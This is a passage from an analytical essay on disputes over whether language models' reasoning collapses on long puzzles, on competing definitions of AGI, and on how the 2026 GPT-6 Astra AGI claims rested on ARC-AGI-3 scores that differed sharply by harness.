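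All-or-nothing scoring would produce a steep fall in scores even if the models had no such limit. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right at every puzzle size, with independent errors, solves the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the 12-disk puzzle 2%.

But Shojaee and colleagues had other evidence. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, with its first error as early as the fourth move. The number of moves can't explain that difference, and the researchers suspected that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training.

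### Output limits and impossible crossings

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, and blamed the design of the experiment.

One of its objections, about River Crossing, was plainly right. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had received zeros on unsolvable puzzles. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They answered that their main finding still held because most of the models were already failing with three pairs.

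Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room, or believed they would. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token allowance fits a solution for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came at well below that number, but suggested that models were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move usually came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. This is a good answer, because a model that makes an illegal move hasn't just stopped early.

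The last objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The programs took fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000. Shojaee and colleagues objected that standard programs for such puzzles are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an integration exam. They have a point, since reproducing a textbook program is weak evidence that a model could work out the method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

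Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, defended Apple's reading in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He conceded that many people also go wrong with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers to handle such problems. A model that can write and run a program meets that standard, so the standard fits poorly with a ban on tools.

### Do the errors merely compound?

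The simple calculation assumes that a model has a fixed 99.9% chance of getting each move right. If so, the number of disks shouldn't affect how likely the model is to fail in its first 50 moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, which suggests that its error rate wasn't constant.

They also tried to remove chance by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. It still collapsed, at eight disks, whereas with normal random sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse, but compounding errors could still have done so, since a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

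Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three models on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts. A constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on, and that the model produces a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions it reduces to

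a = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²))

where a is accuracy and c is the length of the task. The table illustrates how the two accounts differ when both are set to match DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% at eight disks, taking c as the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% | 96% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% | 56% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 18% |
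| 9 | 511 | 3% | 5% |

When errors accumulate, scores stay near perfect for a long stretch and then fall more steeply, which looks more like the collapse in Apple's graphs. This can happen without the model abandoning its method at some critical size. With only 25 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 3% would also score zero more than 40% of the time. Raju and Netrapalli offer their formula as an alternative to the "collapse of reasoning", though it deviates from the data in some cases and fails completely in one.

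Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total, so the models had nothing to plan. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made almost no mistakes on the first step when it answered without written working, but within 15 turns it had the total right less than half the time. Its accuracy on individual steps also fell. The researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and showed that models err more often after seeing their own errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their working didn't have this problem.

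These results change what the algorithm experiment shows. Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that giving the models the algorithm didn't help, and took this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. But if the models were struggling to execute the steps, describing the method to them should make little difference.

The same arithmetic connects the two disputes. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At s = 0.5, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens that task from 69 steps to 693. On a test of long tasks, this gain of less than one percentage point per step would look like a new ability. Sinha and colleagues found large differences in task length among models that wrote out their working. At 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5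 Pro 120.

### Replications and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which suggests that output limits aren't the whole explanation. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Difficulty on this puzzle didn't rise steadily with size, and the failure at three pairs in Apple's experiment was a limit of the models tested there.

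Breaking up the task works much better when the system also catches mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The system treats every move as a separate task, asks the model for answers until one leads the vote by a set margin, and discards responses that look unreliable. Its success is due in large part to the software around the model, so the result applies to the whole system rather than the model alone. It shows that a model's errors on individual moves needn't prevent a very long solution.

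Newer models still fail on long tasks when they have to work unaided. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and report that accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain puzzle size. They hypothesized that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and pattern matching abruptly. But they also give the formula p^L for the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. Any system that makes occasional uncorrected mistakes would show such a collapse, so an abrupt decline doesn't distinguish reasoning from pattern matching.

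*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) compares two more recent models, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to write and run code. The problems get longer as their depth increases.

| Depth | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, with tools | Opus, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
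| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

A constant error rate that gives 3% accuracy at depth 127 would give about 66% at depth 15. Opus's six out of ten is close to that. Sol's ten out of ten fits less well, although ten problems are too few to be sure.

### Which questions the tests settled

The two sides in each dispute did make different predictions, and some of the tests separated them.

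| Test | Rival predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give partial credit for the same answers | The jump disappears, or it remains | It disappeared for GPT-3's arithmetic and on the LaMDA tasks; a bend remained on MMLU when plotted against loss |
| Ask for a few Hanoi moves at a time | The failures disappear if long output causes them, and otherwise remain | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks |
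| Supply the solution method | Scores rise if models can't find the method, and stay low if they can't carry it out | Scores stayed low |
| Let the model write and run code | The failures remain, or they disappear | They almost disappeared |

The last row also bears on a prediction in Apple's reply to its critics. Shojaee and colleagues asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate tools, since both seem to need the same systematic thinking. Sol and Opus failed at long sequences but wrote code that solved the same problems almost every time. For tasks like these, unaided execution was a poor guide to performance with tools. It may be a better guide where no program can do the work, as in a long negotiation, but puzzles can't test this.

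The rest is largely a choice about what words mean. Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from start to goal, so a single slip in a thousand moves counts as a failure to reason. Sinha and colleagues argue that failures of execution shouldn't count as an inability to reason. Both groups could accept every number in the table of Sol's and Opus's results. "Emergent" is also ambiguous, because it can describe a jump in the score that matters to a user or a jump in the model's underlying probabilities. GPT-3's arithmetic score jumped, while its underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

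## Four kinds of definition of artificial general intelligence

Unlike reasoning, which is a single construct, "general intelligence" covers many abilities, so anyone testing for AGI has to decide which ones to include, how much of each is enough and how to combine the results. Researchers take four main approaches: comparing a system's performance with people's, giving it a battery of psychological tests, measuring how efficiently it learns, or estimating how much paid work it could do.

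### Performance compared with people's

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a grid with two axes, depth and breadth. Depth is how well a system performs compared with people, and breadth is either narrow or general. The examples show where the paper placed systems on the grid as of September 2023.

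| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

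To be rated general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It must be capable of these tasks but doesn't have to be deployed on them. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the closest match to most earlier definitions.

The grid has a baseline and a cut-off for each task, but no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and they are vague about how many tasks a system must pass. They say passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. A model that matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks is therefore Competent AGI on one reading and not on the other. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel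 object that generality shouldn't be all or nothing either, and propose five levels of it.

DeepMind's later framework is closer to a usable test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give people the same tasks under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people the system beats. The result is a profile with ten entries and no overall score. So far they have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition.

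The two frameworks also use different reference groups. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would beat the median in Burnell and colleagues' 2026 sample but fall short of "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' 2023 grid.

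### A battery of psychological tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test results rise and fall together across large numbers of people. Ten domains count for 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

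| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has narrower parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

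Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and people grade the systems by hand. This makes the definition less likely to become outdated, because graders can always use the best tests available, but it also makes the score less reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different totals, and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable.

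### Averages and bottlenecks

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90% but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) of 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so evaluators should report the whole profile.

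Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages,

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Lower values of p penalise weak domains more heavily. On the same domain data, GPT-5 gets 58% when p is 1 (a point above the published total), 50% when p is 0.5, 16% at 0 and roughly nothing at −1. The 16% would be zero if Fourati had not replaced zero scores with a tiny positive number. Averaging M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 gives Fourati's "coherence" score, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

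The coherence score is very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in memory storage instead of 0%, a difference few graders could reliably detect, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a percentage point, but its coherence score would have risen from 24% to about 36%.

Stricter averages also depend more on how the domains are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version of the theory that treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues made them two domains. Merging them would give GPT-5 a single memory score of 20%. With nine equally weighted domains, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 61%, and its geometric mean from zero to 54%.

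Fourati points out that 24% is close to the scores of about 18% and 10% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and easier puzzles would have given higher scores. The coherence score would be better supported if it ranked many models in the same order as independent tests do.

The choice of average doesn't affect when a system qualifies as AGI under this definition, because a total of 100% requires full marks in every domain whichever average is used. Different averages can change claims about how far along a system is, such as "more than halfway to AGI", and which systems would pass a lower cut-off.

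For those claims, the right average depends on how much a weakness in one domain holds back the rest, which is partly an empirical question. GPT-5 had no long-term memory storage but could complete many software tasks that take a person two hours, so an overall score of zero would badly understate its usefulness. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lack of memory storage to matter more in work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated context, so a single average can't be right for both kinds of work.

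### Does the battery measure the same thing in a machine?

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing and refining this theory on people. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so a few tests are enough to learn a lot about a person. If someone can solve calculus problems, an examiner can safely assume that person will remember the exam tomorrow. The same inference fails for GPT-5, which scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

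Psychologists call the missing property *measurement invariance*, under which a given score means the same thing in different groups. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the well-established procedures of standardised human tests don't show that the tests measure the same property in machines. Morris and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2023 and wanted researchers to check such tests for construct validity before using them on computers.

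Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They test many narrow abilities directly, so they rely less on inferences from one ability to another. They also cite studies which found that various AI capabilities rise together with the computing power used in training, which suggests that machines may have something like a general factor too. But capabilities could rise together without forming the same ten groups as in people. Researchers could check this by giving the battery to many different models and analysing which scores move together, but two models are too few for that analysis.

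Memory scores also depend on test conditions. Many chatbots make up for poor memory by keeping long conversations in context or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system with its built-in tools. An assistant that saves notes and looks them up later might do badly under the first policy and well under the second, although it behaves identically. Burnell and colleagues admit that their policy has the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds it a better harness, much as a person would when handed a calculator.

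It helps to assess particular conclusions drawn from the battery instead of the battery as a whole. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows psychologists in treating validity as a property of what people infer from a score. For example, a model could answer legal questions correctly through general legal reasoning or by recognising patterns from familiar sources, and only new kinds of case would distinguish the two. GPT-5's score of zero is good evidence that it couldn't retain new information between conversations without help, but its overall score of 57% is much weaker evidence that it was 57% of the way to a human mind.

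### Learning from little

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can increase it as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for the range of tasks, what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The first is much more intelligent by this definition.

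Chollet also has a reply to people who accuse AI's critics of moving the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever a computer learned to do something such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chess was a reasonable proxy for intelligence in people but turned out to be a poor one in machines, which is a legitimate reason to drop it. Someone who said in advance that winning at chess would be enough to show intelligence should still admit they were wrong.

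Chollet put the idea into practice with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to require only the basic knowledge people are born with. Aguilera Briones reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles, which people find easy. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, became part of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra.

The test is narrower than the definition. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles is a proxy for learning efficiency, but it doesn't show how much data a system went through before the test. A high score may also reflect skill specific to that type of puzzle. Chollet defined intelligence in general, so anyone who wants a threshold for AGI has to add one, such as learning as efficiently as a typical adult.

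### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding how to interpret nearly every word, even though it sounds easier to check than intelligence.

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. A system that did 70% of the tasks in every occupation better than people, but couldn't do the other 30%, would outperform humans at most tasks without being able to take over a single job. The choice makes a large difference to forecasts. In expert surveys cited by Aguilera Briones, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for full automation of labour.

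"Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues place the charter's definition at their fourth level, the 99th percentile, although a system that beat the median worker at most jobs would arguably satisfy the wording. "Work" might or might not include physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI meant to exclude it, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. These ambiguities later caused problems because AGI became a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

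Employment and revenue figures, the most obvious evidence, measure deployment rather than capability. Laws or habits can keep a capable system out of a workplace, and a cheap system can replace people even if it does their work less well. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

A direct trial would be better evidence. Researchers could draw a sample of jobs in proportion to the wages paid for them, have the system and experienced workers complete each one, and ask clients to judge the results without knowing which was which. They would also have to record how much supervision the system needed, because the charter says "highly autonomous".

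The trial should use the economy of a fixed year. Otherwise, if AI makes translation nearly free, translation stops being valuable work, and a system could lose credit for jobs it can do. Some forecasters avoid this by asking when AI could automate more than 90% of the roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers adopt it.

### One claim under rival definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones published a comparison of what rival definitions imply about the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed the claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, rather than quoting a particular person, and judged it on evidence about the systems of that time.

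| Definition | Does it certify the claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people on a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are favourable | The claimant can pick the tasks |
| Levels of AGI | No | It rated the systems "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' battery | No | The profile had severe gaps, especially in memory |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | No | The best ARC-AGI-2 entry solved about a quarter of the puzzles |
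| OpenAI's charter | Undetermined | Nobody had shown broad substitution for labour |

Aguilera Briones also considered the view that intelligence is too value-laden for any single definition, which gives no verdict.

The claim held only under a performance definition, which was much looser than the one in Levels of AGI, a performance definition under which the claim failed. The main difference was that Levels of AGI requires breadth, while the looser definition let a system qualify on tasks its supporters had selected. The phrase "well-educated adult" appears in both the claim and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but the claim requires superiority on many tasks, while the definition requires proficiency in all ten domains.

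Aguilera Briones designed the criteria, selected and grouped the definitions, wrote the claim, and did all the scoring. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other raters would agree. The general result is still hard to dispute, because almost any capable system will meet a definition that lets claimants choose the tasks. The individual verdicts are less certain, and they don't apply to models released since.

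### Which definition suits which purpose

Also in June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area, where being vague about the destination matters more as the driver gets closer. Someone leaving Chicago can head west without deciding between San Francisco and San Jose, but near the coast the two require different roads. Similarly, people with different definitions of AGI agree that no system is AGI while every system falls far short of all their definitions. Once a system meets one definition but not another, they need to say which they mean.

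The criteria for choosing between rival measures of temperature apply here too, though none of the four approaches does well on all of them.

| Criterion | Performance | Psychological tests | Learning efficiency | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same result when repeated | Unknown until someone fixes the tasks | Depends on the grader | Puzzles have definite answers, but scores on different versions aren't comparable | Depends on how people define "most" |
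| Predictive power | Good for work that resembles the tasks | Points to likely failures, but isn't meant to predict automation | Should predict how well a system handles unfamiliar problems | Closest to effects on jobs |
| Resistance to gaming | Poor if claimants choose the tasks, better if the tasks are private | Developers can train on similar tests | Private puzzles help, but developers can practise on similar ones | Real work is hard to fake, but a claimant can choose easy jobs |
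| Best purpose | Comparing systems and tracking progress | Finding weaknesses | Guiding research on learning | Planning for changes in employment |

Agreement with independent measures is harder to judge. GPT-5 got 57% on the psychological battery and much less on ARC-AGI-2. If both tests were meant to measure one quantity, at least one would be very inaccurate. But a model can know a great deal and still learn slowly, so both tests may be accurately measuring different properties, and general intelligence, unlike temperature, may not be a single quantity.

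An employment ministry and a research laboratory can therefore reasonably use different definitions. If a system can already do most office work, the ministry should care little whether it learns efficiently, but the laboratory may want to know. Both could also drop "AGI" from their reports and state the result they need.

A public ruling, such as one that triggers a legal duty, has stricter requirements. Aguilera Briones rated the definitions for this purpose and rated the psychological battery and Chollet's approach highest, because each has a concrete test and a stated comparison group. Even with these two, someone would have to set the questions in advance and appoint an adjudicator with no stake in the answer.

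All four kinds of definition are poor choices for deciding when AI has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or one able to attack power grids, could arrive before or after AGI. A government worried about either ability should test for it directly. It may sensibly accept some false alarms that would be unacceptable in a ruling on whether a company has built AGI.

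## Whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI: one model, two scores

In September 2026 two technology executives said that AGI had arrived, without saying which definition they meant. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, posted that AGI had arrived.

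Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and pointed out that no contract depended on it any longer, according to another reporter's account relayed by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next. Huang had given a definition in March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post didn't mention it.

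Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model itself an apparent advance and said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, also objected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive's statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

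Much of the argument therefore turned to Astra's most striking test result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra had scored 99.9% or 62.7%, depending on the harness.

### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed the games to measure how efficiently a system learns. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Scores for commercial models come from 55 games that the Foundation doesn't publish.

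For each level the AI completes, the Foundation compares the number of actions it took, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time before each one. Later levels carry more weight, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total is the average over all games. At launch in March, an AI earned no bonus for beating the baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By April the Foundation allowed a small bonus, which can make up for a weaker level in the same game.

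Very different performances can produce the same total. A model would score about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline in 63% of the games and scored zero in the rest. The second pattern is probably closer to how current models play, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once models have worked out the rules, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

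### The people behind the baseline

The Foundation paid 486 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, to try 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a game could enter the test only if at least two of the ten completed every level, and the Foundation dropped or revised games that were too hard. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

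This baseline is higher than the typical tester's performance. Suppose four people out of ten finish a level. The Foundation takes the third-fastest of the four and ignores the six who failed, so an AI that matches the baseline has done better than seven of the ten. The levels come in a fixed order, so only people who got through the early ones contribute to the baseline for the late ones, which carry most of the marks. METR similarly averages only successful attempts in its human timings.

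The selection also affects the Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. Every game had at least two solvers, but the average tester did not score 100%. In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had arranged the analysis to get the result it wanted. This is a fair criticism of the 100% claim, and an average that included failed attempts would have been a better figure to print beside the AI scores. It is a weak criticism of Astra's result, because a strict baseline and the removal of games that people found too difficult both make it harder for an AI to do well.

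### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much working the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
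| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between requests. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses its hidden reasoning after each request. The adapter preserves that reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. Astra can then build on its earlier reasoning instead of reconstructing it from notes.

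Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With no reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. The six adapter scores span 3.2 points, and the best came at high effort rather than maximum, so the differences among them may be mostly noise. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its working into the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

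ARC Prize says the two set-ups measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one.

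The new policy relaxed a rule from April, when the Foundation said its official scores would not use a harness because a harness can contain a person's knowledge of the games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The adapter differs because, by OpenAI's account, its settings don't target ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can use the same features. The new policy therefore keeps most of the old rule's protection against scores that depend on a person's knowledge of the games. Readers can't tell from a description of the harness whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

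The adapter seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The testers had no notepad and couldn't run code, but they remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the standard harness takes that memory away from a model. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because they all get the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count the adapter as a workaround for a weak memory, and Burnell and colleagues would probably count it as part of the system. Here, the two views lead to scores more than 35 points apart.

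### 99.9% beside 7.8%

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, included a table comparing Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to better match real-world use. Sol's score came from the standard harness.

A reader who missed the footnote would conclude that the new model had scored almost 13 times as much as the old one. In the standard harness the ratio is eight, still a very large gain. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, about 55 separate the two models in the standard harness, and the other 37 separate Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. The comparison includes no score for Sol with the adapter, so it doesn't show how much the adapter would have helped the older model. It might have helped a lot, since Nvidia built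 a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The technology site TNW (The Next Web) wrote that article partly to correct its earlier reporting. Its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses, and a follow-up had described human parity on the same basis. In the correction, TNW gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison.

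The new headline went too far the other way. A harness can't play a game without a model, so the 99.9% is a score for the two together. TNW also wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of this score, although Brockman hadn't tied his remark to any particular test. But TNW was careful about motives, and said that OpenAI was "not hiding anything here". It also reported that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists had given 98.6%. That is the adapter's score at maximum effort, so the later figure may only reflect OpenAI's stated practice of reporting the best score at any effort level.

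### Checks against other tests

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation; the Lovelace Test, which requires it to create something its designers can't explain; the Coffee Test, which requires it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nilsson's Employment Test, which requires it to do the jobs people are paid for. The Society found that none of them was generally accepted. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it could list only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it reported that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed abilities. The missing results are a gap in the evidence that Astra was AGI, but they aren't evidence that it would fail the tests.

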